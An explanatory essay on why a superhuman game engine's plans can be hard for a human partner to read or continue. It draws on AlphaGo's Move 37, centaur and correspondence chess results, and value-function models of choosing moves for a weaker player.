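# Mismatched world models in human-AI teams: why a superhuman system's plans can be unreadable to its human partner

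## What does it mean for a person and a machine to hold different models of the same task?

When a person and a machine work on the same task, each predicts what will follow from an action. If their predictions differ, the machine may choose a step that its human partner cannot understand or build on. The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where the professionals watching did not expect one.

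Commentators at first thought Move 37 was a mistake, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*. In an online discussion, *What was so great about Move 37*, a Go player describes how one of them, Redmond, placed the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, sure that someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee thought for nearly 15 minutes before he responded. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000.

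Opinions differ on how good move 37 was. Hassabis calls it decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The main developer of KataGo, a more recent Go program, is less impressed. He says in the same online discussion that, according to today's stronger programs, the move hardly changed the evaluation of the position, Lee's reply was fine, and AlphaGo had other moves about equally good. Although move 37 is therefore weak evidence of genius, it is good evidence that a program's play can be unreadable, since people who had spent their lives on the game could not tell whether it was a sound move or a data-entry error.

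### The basic terms, and one chess position

Most experiments on this problem use chess, which has superhuman programs, accurate models of human play and undisputed results. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) includes a chess position that illustrates the difficulty. It is White's turn, and most players would keep playing on the kingside, the half of the board where the kings start, by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, instead moves the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board.

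Its calculation runs to eight White moves. White's queen and rook line up on the c-file, a pawn advance drives Black's queen from d6 to d5, and White lets that queen take a bishop on c6. On move 44, a white knight moves back off the c-file, so that the rook behind it attacks Black's queen while the knight attacks a black rook.

A *world model* is whatever an agent uses to predict what will follow from an action, including what other agents will do. AlphaZero's world model contains Black's replies to the queen move. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each situation: here the typical human policy puts most of its weight on the rook capture, and AlphaZero's puts it on the queen move. A *value function* gives the expected final result from a situation, given who plays on from there and how. In symbols,

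V(s, π) = E[z | s, π],

where s is the position, z is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss) and π stands for the policies of everyone who still has moves to make. The π is easy to forget. The queen move has one value if AlphaZero makes the next seven White moves, and may have quite another if a club player makes them.

An *Elo rating* measures playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player rated R₁ can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)) per game against a player rated R₂, so a 100-point lead predicts a score of 64% and a 400-point lead predicts 91%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives a range for human ratings of roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, though the exact numbers vary with the pool of players.

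### How Stockfish and Leela choose moves, and how Maia predicts them

Stockfish, by general reputation the strongest chess program, or engine, works mainly by search. It tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on down a branching tree. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches with a small neural network, then passes the scores back up the tree, assuming that each side will take its best option. To save time, it abandons a line as soon as one reply shows that the line is worse than an option it has already found.

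Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, relies more on what it has learned. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a policy (a probability for each legal move) and a value (a forecast of the result). Monte Carlo tree search then mostly explores the moves that the policy rates as likely, and corrects the policy's ratings using the values of the positions it reaches. The network learns by playing against copies of itself (self-play). It starts with random settings, plays using the search, and is adjusted to predict both the moves that the search chose and the final results. A better network improves the search, whose choices become the next training target. A new network design from Monroe and colleagues added over 100 Elo points to Leela, and versions with such networks beat Stockfish in several elite computer tournaments.

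No human being appears anywhere in Leela's loop. Its forecasts, like Stockfish's, take for granted that strong play will follow on both sides.

Maia instead predicts which move a person of a given rating will play. Its developers trained it on tens of millions of human games at a chosen level. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) explains that Maia does no search during play. The version the paper uses most, Maia 1100, imitates players at roughly the 20th percentile of Lichess, a free chess site. The usual measure of accuracy is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most likely move is the one the human played.

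On that measure, the newest predictor is also the best. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, added the state of both players' clocks to the network design of Maia-3, the previous leader. Under Maia-3's own test rules, which leave out games in time trouble, their model matched 57.88% of human moves, compared with 57.46% for Maia-3. On a wider, unfiltered set of about 1.49 million positions, the figures were 56.79% and 55.45%. The gap was widest, at almost five percentage points, when a player had under 5% of the starting time left. The new model lost nearly all of that lead when the researchers gave it clock readings from unrelated positions.

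The earlier figures have been superseded, but they show how quickly prediction has improved. On a single test set, Monroe and colleagues report 51.6% for the original Maia of 2020, 52.0% for Maia-2, 55.9% for a rival called Allie and 57.1% for Maia-3. Results from different test sets are not directly comparable. For example, *Otter* (2026), another predictor that uses the clock, reports 55.23% against a published 53.25% for Maia-2.

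No model could reach 100% accuracy, so 57% is better than it may sound. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same amateur player will not always choose the same move in the same position. The models also give a probability for each possible move, so Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, also report the probability that the model gave to the move the person made. These probabilities are the useful part for a machine that has to plan around a partner, because it can use them to estimate how often the partner will play the rook capture and how often they will play something worse.

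### Where the two models come apart

A machine may represent the situation in concepts that its human partner lacks. Schut and colleagues represent human knowledge as a set H and machine knowledge as a set M, and argue that for AlphaZero, M − H, the knowledge found only in the machine, is not empty. They conjecture that human players have fixed habits about which ideas matter in which kind of position, while AlphaZero has formed its own links between positions and ideas. In the queen-move position, a player who follows the human habit of focusing on the kingside may never consider the queenside.

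Partners who share every concept can still disagree about who stands better in a chess position, because one of them predicts further ahead or by other means. A competent player knows the standard ideas of lining up heavy pieces on a file, giving up a bishop and uncovering an attack, but may still not see at move 37 that they combine at move 44. If the partners differ only in how they predict, their disagreement should shrink once someone plays the line through on a board.

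Sometimes a person and a machine differ mainly in trained judgement, not in how deeply they calculate. KataGo's developer reports that a recent network gives AlphaGo's move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search, whereas Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. This suggests that calculation accounts for little of the difference. In the developer's experience, Go programs outclass people in positions where many moves differ only slightly and sharp tactics don't decide the outcome, but professionals still occasionally out-calculate the best programs in tactical fights. A longer list of variations would do little to help a person who lacks the machine's judgement.

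The last difference concerns who plays next. Suppose the human partner has followed AlphaZero's whole line and agrees that White is better. That evaluation assumes AlphaZero's continuation. If the person takes over at move 40 and does not find the bishop sacrifice, the game follows a different line, whose value neither partner has estimated. Partners can have this problem even when they agree on every concept and every evaluation, because the value function depends on π, the policy that chooses the later moves.

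Even a machine that models its partner can get the partner wrong. Dziwniel and Lu measured how far human moves fell below Stockfish's best move, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The average loss was 60 centipawns per move when players had plenty of time and 136 when they had less than 5% of it left. Under that time pressure, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, but a model of human play without clock data blundered on only 9.5%, so it underestimated how often people blunder when short of time. A model may also fail to match the individual partner. As *Matilda* (2026) notes, the Maia models capture the population at a skill level. Adapting the original Maia to one person raised accuracy by four to five points but took at least 5,000 of that person's games, which few human partners could supply.

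People can also hold mistaken models of the machine. In 1996 the world champion Garry Kasparov watched IBM's chess computer Deep Blue push a pawn to a square where he could easily take it, and he thought it "a wonderful and extremely human move", in an account Wei quotes in *Chasm of comprehension*. After losing the rematch in 1997, he wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger", as Nautilus reports in *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human*. But Deep Blue ran on search and hand-made scoring rules. Twenty years later, according to KataGo's developer, the Go commentators made the opposite mistake. They thought of programs as brute-force calculators, but the one they encountered excelled at intuition.

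A person who tries to work out the plan behind a chess engine's move may be looking for something that was never there, at least in the form a person would give it. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of 84 groups of chess studies, warn that a strong move is not in itself evidence of strategic planning. People are still tempted to read a mind into the moves, and they have some excuse. According to a commentary from the Future of Life Institute, early chess programs had weaknesses that an observer could describe in psychological terms (the program "doesn't understand center strategy very well"), but such descriptions stopped working as the programs improved.

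In chess, the person and the engine both have the complete rules and the full board position, so the only thing left to predict is what the players will do. Researchers can therefore use chess to test gaps in concepts, evaluation and expected behaviour, but not disagreements about how the world works. For example, a doctor and a diagnostic system might disagree about whether a drug will help, and the true answer there is much harder to check than in chess.

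### Understanding a plan and carrying it on

"Unreadable" can mean that a person doesn't understand a plan or that they can't continue it, and either can happen without the other.

Schut and colleagues define a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that serves one or more concepts, where "deliberate" means that there is a reason behind it. On this view, understanding a plan means grasping that reason. Hamade and colleagues instead count a strong agent's action as interpretable if and only if a weaker agent can find an effective way to follow it up. They start from a problem familiar to chess players, who adopt an engine's recommended move and then find that they cannot follow it up. Go professionals seem to have had the same problem after 2016. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) describes them copying AlphaGo's unfamiliar opening moves in tournaments without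 clearly consistent success, perhaps because they did not know how best to continue.

The follow-up standard has the practical advantage of not requiring an explanation, and some moves may have none worth having. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could explain move 37 in words that would be more than "curiosity-stopping". Hamade and colleagues make the same point about chess in general. A researcher can still stop the machine, hand the position to a weaker player and count the results.

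But "interpretability" is an odd name for the thing measured, because understanding a plan is different from being able to carry it out. An amateur in the online discussion of move 37 says that players at his level have dropped whole families of openings because they heard that programs rate them badly, though they lack the skill to see every reason why. They follow the new sequences well enough without understanding them. The queen move to c1 is the opposite case. A grandmaster could explain its idea, *regroup the pieces on the queenside*, to a beginner in a minute, but the beginner would then have to find, alone and six moves later, that White should let the bishop go.

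Whether a partner can continue a plan also depends on who the partner is and how much time they have left on the clock. A player rated 1100 may not know how to continue from a chess position that gives a grandmaster no trouble.

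## Did human and engine teams beat engines alone, and do they still?

A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed Advanced Chess, a form of chess in which both players could use a computer during the game. He tried it in León, Spain, in June 1998, in a six-game match against Veselin Topalov, one of the world's leading grandmasters. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. He attributed the difference to the engines, which let both players check their tactics and so removed most of his advantage in calculation.

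In chess, a *centaur* is a person who consults engines and then makes the final choice. A centaur team shows *augmentation* if it does better than the person would alone, and *synergy* if it also does better than the machine would alone. Nobody doubts the augmentation, since a club player who copies Stockfish's moves will beat the world champion. Synergy is harder to show, and the León match could not show it because no engine played there on its own. Researchers still rarely look for it. In Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey, which covers 2023 to 2026, only seven of the 84 groups of studies evaluated synergy, and none of the seven involved a language model.

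### The freestyle tournaments and Kasparov's claim

A fair test needs a tournament that both engines and centaurs (teams of humans and engines) can enter. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight "freestyle" tournaments, open to people, programs and centaurs, on a server run by the German company ChessBase. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, although engines were already superhuman by then.

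Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with club-level ratings, won the first event as "ZackS", finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They ran several engines on three computers. Kasparov's 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* credits their skill at coaching the machines to look very deeply into positions. The Marginal Revolution blog post *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* describes a similar division of labour as usual, in which the human seldom added chess judgement and mostly decided which program to follow when the programs gave conflicting advice.

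Kasparov drew a general lesson from the result, writing that a weak human with a machine and a better process had proved superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. People have quoted this ever since as a rule for working with AI, but his evidence was little more than that one tournament. He also inferred the quality of the process from the team's win. Testing the claim would require measuring the process separately from the result, or at least checking whether the same kind of team keeps winning.

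In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023), Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch compared the same players' results in conventional, centaur and engine tournaments to test whether skill at ordinary chess carries over to playing with engines. That skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to success with engines. The researchers describe this as two linked effects. In *substitution*, the engine takes over the work by which people used to win, so their old advantage disappears. In *complementation*, how well players work with the engine becomes a new difference between them.

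This supports Kasparov's view that the human need not be a strong player. The evidence is weaker for his view that how the human works with the engine matters. Some players may do consistently better with engines because they have a better method of consulting them, but faster computers or longer preparation could also explain their results.

### Grading the moves

A few decisive games can determine tournament standings, so Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) graded individual moves. Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, analysed the games with the newly released Stockfish 4. He recorded how often each player chose Stockfish's preferred move, and how much their moves lowered Stockfish's evaluation of their position on average. A third measure scaled that loss to the state of the game, because people make noticeably larger errors when one side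 is already ahead by about a pawn, and engines do too, to a slightly lesser extent. He excluded positions in which one side led by more than three pawns.

For the years 2005 to 2008, Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have filled about half of any list of the best performances. On matching Stockfish's choices, freestyle teams had 8 of the top 10 performances, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both measures of error, however, they had slightly less than half of the best performances.

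Regan does not settle why the teams did so much better on one measure than on the others. One possible reason is that a team consulting several engines tends to play moves the engines agree on, and another strong engine like Stockfish is likely to agree too. A team can match Stockfish more often without playing better, because a few large mistakes can outweigh many small ones. The error measures take the size of mistakes into account, so they are probably the better guide to quality, and on them the teams and engines were roughly even.

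But the teams and engines played under unequal conditions. The engines that matched or beat the teams on error came mainly from CEGT, a group that runs long matches between engines. In a 60-move game, a CEGT engine had 180 minutes, while a freestyle team had between 75 and 120, depending on the tournament. Considering time alone, the teams did well to keep up. However, they may have had more computing power, since ZackS had three computers and an engine entered alone might have had one. Regan also analysed correspondence championships, where players have days for each move, but a high score there could come from the extra time as easily as from the human.

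Regan's choice of Stockfish to judge the moves deserves some confidence, because it did not yet exist under that name when the tournaments took place. An earlier version of the study had used Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka, so their moves might have matched its choices simply because they had followed those versions' advice. Regan also gave Stockfish less time per move than the players had, rarely more than 20 seconds. He argued that it could still detect differences in quality, much as a net can be used to compare the density of particles in two bodies of water even if most of the particles slip through.

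When he added engines from the five years after the last freestyle tournament, the teams kept their lead in matching moves, and the gap in error between teams and engines narrowed. Synergy is therefore plausible for 2005 to 2008. The tournament victories point towards it, and the move grades show that teams could at least roughly match engines that had more time.

### A centaur made of two programs

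Centaur players told interviewers that they succeeded partly because they knew their engine's strengths and their own. It is odd that people could judge this about an engine that plays much better than they do. Shoresh and Loewenstein studied that judgement separately by building a centaur without a human player.

One partner was a Maia model trained on players rated around 1900, and the other was a Leela network. Neither searched ahead. In each position, both programs proposed a move. If they agreed, the team played it; otherwise a third component, the *manager*, picked one of the two. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, starting from each of 500 varied openings once with each colour.

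In the main experiment, the researchers chose a Leela network about as strong as Maia and limited Stockfish to the shallowest search. They then compared several managers. The Elo column below shows their scores converted with the rating formula.

| Who chose between the two moves | Share of points | Elo compared with Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Leela alone) | 35% | −36 |
| Nobody (Maia alone) | 40% | 0 |
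| Stockfish 14, shallowest search | 48% | +55 |
| Stockfish 14, best result at any depth | 50% | +72 |
| Trained manager | 54% | +101 |
| Oracle | 80% | +310 |

The *oracle* approximates an ideal chooser. It simulates the rest of the game after each proposed move, with the stronger partner continuing against an exact copy of the opponent, and picks the move that led to the better result. The gain of about 310 points shows that the two programs have very different strengths, even though their overall scores are close. But part of the gain comes from knowing the opponent rather than the partners. No real player can look up the opponent's future replies, so a legal manager could not achieve the full gain.

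As manager, Stockfish scored the two moves with its own evaluation and chose the one with the higher score. Deeper search barely helped the team, which never got much more than 50% of the points, although Stockfish at depth 15 would have taken 94% if it had played the games itself. Its evaluation assumes that Stockfish will also play the later moves, but Maia and Leela will play them, so it uses the wrong π in the notation of the previous section. Shoresh and Loewenstein compare this to the "curse of knowledge", an expert's difficulty in imagining what less expert people will do.

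The trained manager received only the position, not the moves the partners had proposed. To train it, the researchers collected positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, played out both moves with the current manager in charge of the rest of the game, and used the results to improve the manager. They repeated this several times. The manager therefore learned how good each choice was for this particular team, given the mistakes the team would make later.

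The manager seems to have learned some chess. Its network paid more attention to occupied squares than to empty ones, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces, although nobody had shown it how the pieces move. The safer conclusion is therefore that knowing the subject helps a manager less than knowing the partners, at least when the partners are about equal. It would be risky to treat the experiment as proof that a manager needs no knowledge of the subject.

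To test unequal partners, the researchers kept Maia as it was and paired it with three successively stronger Leela networks, against a correspondingly stronger Stockfish. At the first step up, the trained manager still produced a small gain over Leela alone, but the Stockfish manager now did better. At the next two steps, neither produced any gain. The oracle still achieved considerable gains while rarely choosing Maia. Most of Maia's value to the team apparently came from a few decisions per game, which neither of the other managers could identify.

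Shoresh and Loewenstein mention a strong version of Kasparov's claim, that in a team with a much better machine, the human's subject skill does not matter at all and the benefit comes from things like configuring the machine. In their own unequal teams, however, the manager with expert knowledge did better than the one without, until the gap between teammates grew too large for either manager.

The mixture also made poor use of computing power. A depth-15 search used to choose between Maia and Leela brought the team to about 50%, while the same search used to play the game itself would have brought it to 94%. A real centaur faces the same trade-off whenever an engine could use the clock time that the human spends thinking.

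### What correspondence chess shows today

Freestyle chess has no comparable series of tournaments today. According to Marginal Revolution, engines have been so strong for years that it no longer made sense to add a human to choose between them. Engines now differ in how they work, so choosing between them has become useful again, but a program can do it. The post quotes a report on a system that Tom Zahavy of DeepMind and his colleagues built. The system combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero trained for different strategies and switches to another when one gets stuck. It played better than AlphaZero alone.

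Human-engine teams still compete in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to consult engines. Wins have almost disappeared. If human choices still made a large difference, the best players should keep beating the others. ICCF's crosstables for the *World Championship 18 Final*, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* show that the winning margin shrank, and the other finals in the table below fit the same pattern.

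| Final | Played | Champion | Champion's wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | Hans Berliner | +12 |
| 18th | 2003–2005 | Joop van Oosterom | +8 in 14 games |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | Marjan Šemrl | +6 in 16 games |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | Aleksandr Dronov | +3 in 16 games |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards | +2 |

Van Oosterom drew 43% of his games, Šemrl 63% and Dronov 81%. Ten players shared the title in the 33rd final, which ended in 2025.

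The players differ even less than the remaining wins suggest. Edwards (2023), the 32nd champion, says in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of his two wins came from a clerical error. Critics say the other came from an opponent who left the tournament. In the US Chess forum discussion *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one member noticed that nobody in the championship final except the last-placed player had won or lost more than two games. The member ran a couple of that player's losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even. Another member recalled a recent tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game.

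Something similar happened in the final of a correspondence World Cup that ended in June 2026. The games were Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes prepared openings less useful. *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final*, a report by the Polish correspondence chess body KSzGK, says that several players lost games by running out of time and that this significantly distorted the standings. The number of decisive games in such events therefore partly reflects illness, neglect and typing mistakes.

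Edwards thinks that until recently the human still added something to the engine's play. In one game, a published opening book gave only one move, castling, and the engines of the time rated it highly because it kept an extra pawn. Edwards knew that the resulting endgame was a draw, since the defender could blockade the dark squares. He played a rook move instead, reached a different endgame and won. In 2017, he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with an opening idea that he describes as "human inspired and computer confirmed". The idea appears to lose a piece, and its point becomes clear only several moves later.

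Edwards's example from the championship itself, a draw against Sergey Osipov, is less encouraging. He had a four-step plan to force Black's b-pawn down the board and then attack on the other side. He needed 37 moves to make the pawn advance to b5. He believed he could force it one square further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another way, and the game was drawn on move 119. Edwards considers this kind of long manoeuvring in a fixed pawn structure people's main remaining hope, because the plan extends further ahead than the engine can search.

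An engine can be far better overall and still misjudge a particular kind of position, as the drawn endgame shows. Sceptics therefore seem too quick to conclude that a move no superhuman engine would consider is most likely a worse move. The Osipov game is still weak evidence for a human contribution. The engines may well have been unable to find the manoeuvre, but the game was drawn, and an engine playing alone would probably have drawn it too.

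The draws do not prove the sceptics right either. If chess is a draw with good play, as most experts assume, two strong engines will draw almost every game, and a human's contribution has to be large to turn a draw into a win. The championships also don't test humans with engines against engines alone, because every entrant can consult engines and none is officially an engine playing by itself. Settling the dispute would take a match between a correspondence champion with a full set of tools and an unattended engine, with the same hardware and number of days, over enough games to produce some wins. None of the results described here comes from such a match, but they do suggest that whatever the human adds is now too small to win many games between well-equipped opponents.

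### Why the human's share shrinks

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern beyond chess in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the teams performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two partners alone. Teams tended to outperform the stronger partner when it was the human and to underperform it when it was the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the averages describe older systems, but in chess the AI has been the stronger partner for two decades.

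Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a person and an AI each see some of the available clues and estimate an unknown quantity, such as the probability that a patient has a disease. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person treats the AI's estimate as independent of their own, an error known as *correlation neglect*, and so counts the shared clues twice. A doctor makes this mistake if she takes an AI's diagnosis as confirmation of her own when both rest on the same X-ray.

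Let τ_H and τ_A stand for the precision of the person's and the AI's information, and τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. (Precision is the inverse of variance, so more is better.) With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the average squared errors are

person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

person using the AI: 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T².

The second term in the last line is the loss caused by the overlap. If λ is zero, the term vanishes and the team always beats both partners. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how good the AI is. Suppose τ₀ and τ_H both equal 1. With an overlap of 0.45, the team does best until the AI is about 1.55 times as precise as the person, and beyond that the AI does better alone. With an overlap of 0.67, a weak AI makes the team worse than the person alone, and the team does best only while the AI's precision is between 0.68 and 1.10 times the person's.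 Above an overlap of 0.75, the team is never best.

As the AI improves, the benefit of the person's extra clues shrinks faster than the error added by counting shared clues twice. For a very strong AI, the formulas imply that the person improves the result only if the AI lacks more than about half of what the person knows. Someone who knew exactly how the two sets of clues overlapped could not make the result worse, because they could give their own opinion the right weight. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to recognise shared clues and training AI systems to predict what people miss.

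The model contains no chess data, and a single estimate is much simpler than a game of 60 moves. In chess, both partners also see the whole board, so the "clues" would have to be things each partner notices or knows how to judge. Still, the model fits the history quite well. Edwards's knowledge of the blockade was a clue that the engines of the time did not have. Once an engine judges such endgames correctly, a human adds nothing new by pointing them out. Modern players also prepare with engines, so a player's instinct may match the engine's move because of earlier engine advice, which means their agreement is not a reliable second opinion.

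The simulated centaur points to another reason, which isn't in the model. Even if the human still has knowledge that the engine lacks, they must recognise the few positions where it matters. If a centaur overrules Stockfish ten times in a game and is right once, the nine wrong decisions will probably outweigh the good one. As the engine improves, those positions become rarer and each wrong intervention does more harm.

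### Consulting an engine and taking over from one

A centaur has an easier job than a person who takes over a position an engine created. Before every move, the centaur can check the engine's recommendation, try alternatives and see how the engine would answer each reply. A centaur who follows a sacrifice without understanding it can still consult the engine on the next move. Edwards could consult an engine for days at a time. He also devised his long plan against Osipov himself, so he did not have to work out anyone else's intentions.

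The Maia and Leela team is an intermediate case. The programs did not consult each other, and either might have to move next in a position that the other had steered towards. Shoresh and Loewenstein had considered that frequent switching might ruin both programs' plans. But when a coin toss decided each disagreement, the team scored between Maia's result and Leela's, so switching did no visible damage. The two programs were about equally strong, though. A superhuman engine that alternates moves with a weaker player, without consultation, can leave that player in positions that only the engine can handle.

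## Why can the best move be the wrong one for a partner who must follow it up?

Unlike a centaur, a player who takes over from an engine must continue without its help. The engine's first choice may be a poor move for that player, even if the engine's analysis is flawless, because of what engines assume about the rest of the game.

### Two values for one position

Stockfish's search assumes *optimal continuation*, meaning that every later move will be the best available. Write s_a for the position that arises when a player in position s makes move a, and π_opt for best play by everyone. When it is the player's turn, the value is

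V(s, π_opt) = max_a V(s_a, π_opt).

On the opponent's turn, the maximum becomes a minimum. Engines can't calculate most positions to the end of the game, so Stockfish's scores only approximate this value.

Now suppose a person plays on. Let π_H(a | s) be the probability that this person plays move a in position s, which is the kind of number the Maia models supply. On the person's turn, the value is now an average over the moves they might make:

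V(s, π_H) = Σ_a π_H(a | s) · V(s_a, π_H).

Unlike a maximum, which uses only the best move, an average includes the person's blunders, weighted by how often the person makes them. The values on the right-hand side are averages too, so the formula also includes blunders that may come ten moves later.

An engine choosing for itself should pick the move with the highest V(s_a, π_opt), but an engine choosing for this person should pick the one with the highest V(s_a, π_H). To see when the two choices differ, let L(a) be what imperfect play costs after move a:

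L(a) = V(s_a, π_opt) − V(s_a, π_H).

If the engine rates move A above move B, then B is still the better move for the person whenever

L(A) − L(B) > V(s_A, π_opt) − V(s_B, π_opt).

The engine's advice is bad for a partner when its move is harder to follow up than the alternative, and the partner's extra mistakes lose more than the engine's margin between the two moves. A weak partner alone doesn't make the advice bad. A beginner loses a lot through mistakes after almost any move, but if the loss is the same after either move, the engine's ranking still holds.

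Chess software often displays evaluations as winning chances, which can hide the problem. According to Stockfish's official FAQ, a score of +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. But Park (2026) points out in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* that this conversion comes from games the engine played against itself. Lichess bases its own conversion on players rated about 2300, so neither percentage is a forecast for a player rated 1100.

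### A worked example

Suppose a player has two candidate moves. Move A begins a combination that needs three exact replies. The expected score is 0.95 if the player finds all three and 0.20 if they miss any. Move B leads to a simple position with an expected score of 0.70, whoever plays on. The engine would find every reply, so it values A at 0.95 and recommends it over B by a margin of 0.25.

A partner who finds each reply with probability 0.6 completes the combination with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. For that partner, A is worth

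0.216 × 0.95 + 0.784 × 0.20 = 0.36,

which is about half the value of B. Imperfect play costs 0.59 after A and nothing after B, far more than the engine's margin.

Suppose instead that the engine stays in the game and a coin decides who makes each reply. The chance of a correct reply rises to 0.8, the chance of all three to 0.512, and the value of A to 0.58. B is still better. In general, if the partner makes a fraction f of the moves, each reply is correct with probability 1 − 0.4f, and A beats B only if

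(1 − 0.4f)³ > 2/3,

so the partner must make fewer than about 32% of the moves. Even if the engine were certain to make two of the three replies itself, A would be worth only 0.65, because a single weak link is enough to break the chain.

The answer changes quickly with the partner's skill:

| Chance the partner finds each reply | Value of A if the partner plays on alone | Value of A if a coin decides each move | Share of moves the engine must make for A to beat B |
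|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.46 | over 79% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.58 | over 68% |
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.75 | over 37% |
| 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | over 3% |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 | none |

The longer the plan, the more reliably the partner must find each reply. With the same scores at stake, a partner playing on alone needs to find each one 87% of the time if the plan requires three replies, and 96% of the time if it requires ten.

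Real positions are usually more forgiving than this example, because there may be more than one good reply and a player who misses the best one can often recover. The example also treats the three replies as independent, although a player who understands the idea behind a combination will probably find the remaining moves.

Barthelemy (2025) multiplies probabilities in the same way in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* to estimate how hard engine lines are for people. He sets the chance of finding the best move at 1 / (1 + e^(−g/k)), where g is the gap in centipawns between the best and second-best moves and k depends on the player's skill. The value of k is about 100 for a beginner, 50 for an intermediate player and 10 for an expert. He multiplies these chances over eight half-moves, four by each side, because a player must also foresee the opponent's moves.

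For positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship, the formula gives beginners a typical chance of about 1% of getting the whole line right, and experts often more than 6%. Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations are often of limited practical use to people, especially non-experts. The percentages are calculated from assumed skill levels, though, and no beginner tried to find the moves.

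The formula also implies that the worst mistakes are the easiest to avoid. Missing the reply in combination A loses 0.75 of a point, so the gap between the best and second-best moves would be huge, and even a beginner would nearly always find the reply. The example depends on replies that are both vital and hard to see. Chess has such moves, including some quiet moves and sacrifices, but a measure of difficulty based only on the gap cannot identify them.

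### Positions that are equal only for the engine

If the two value functions differ, some positions that an engine rates as equal should favour one side when people play them. Park tested this in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, using 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero. Lichess players reached these positions about 16 million times in the October 2025 games that Park sampled.

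For each position, Park measured the *skew*, how far White's results departed from what the players' ratings predicted. To check whether the skews were just noise, Park split the accounts into two non-overlapping groups and measured every position in each. Among positions from the same family of openings, an extra point of skew in the first group went with an extra 0.69 of a point in the second, whereas noise would have given a figure near zero. The pattern appeared again in games from June 2026, and players on the side the skew disfavoured also spent longer thinking.

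The typical skew is small, about two percentage points of White's score. The study does not prove that the positions cause it, because people choose their openings, and those who choose a particular line may know it better than their rating suggests. Comparing positions only within an opening family removes some of this bias, but not all of it. Park's result is still good evidence that an engine's score does not fully predict how people will do. It also suggests that the difference in ordinary balanced openings is much smaller than in the worked example.

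### Choosing a single move for someone else

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, used the second value function to choose moves for people and tested the choices with real players. In their set-up, a machine watches a person play and may sometimes replace the person's move with its own. It needs rules for when to step in and what to play. A budget, B, caps the share of moves it may replace, since interruptions distract the person and reduce their autonomy.

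Let Q(s, a) be the expected score if the machine plays a in position s and the person makes all later moves for their side. A chess game awards no points before it ends, so this is just V(s_a, π_H). The benefit of stepping in is

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s, π_H),

the expected score with the machine's move minus the expected score if it stays out. The machine should play the move with the highest Q, at the point in the game where that move brings the largest Δ. The researchers call this strategy Valuemax.

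For a perfect player, Δ is never positive, because the player's own move already has the highest Q. A person's V is an average of Q over the moves they might play, so whenever those moves differ in value, at least one is better than the average and has a positive Δ. The machine looks for positions where Δ is large.

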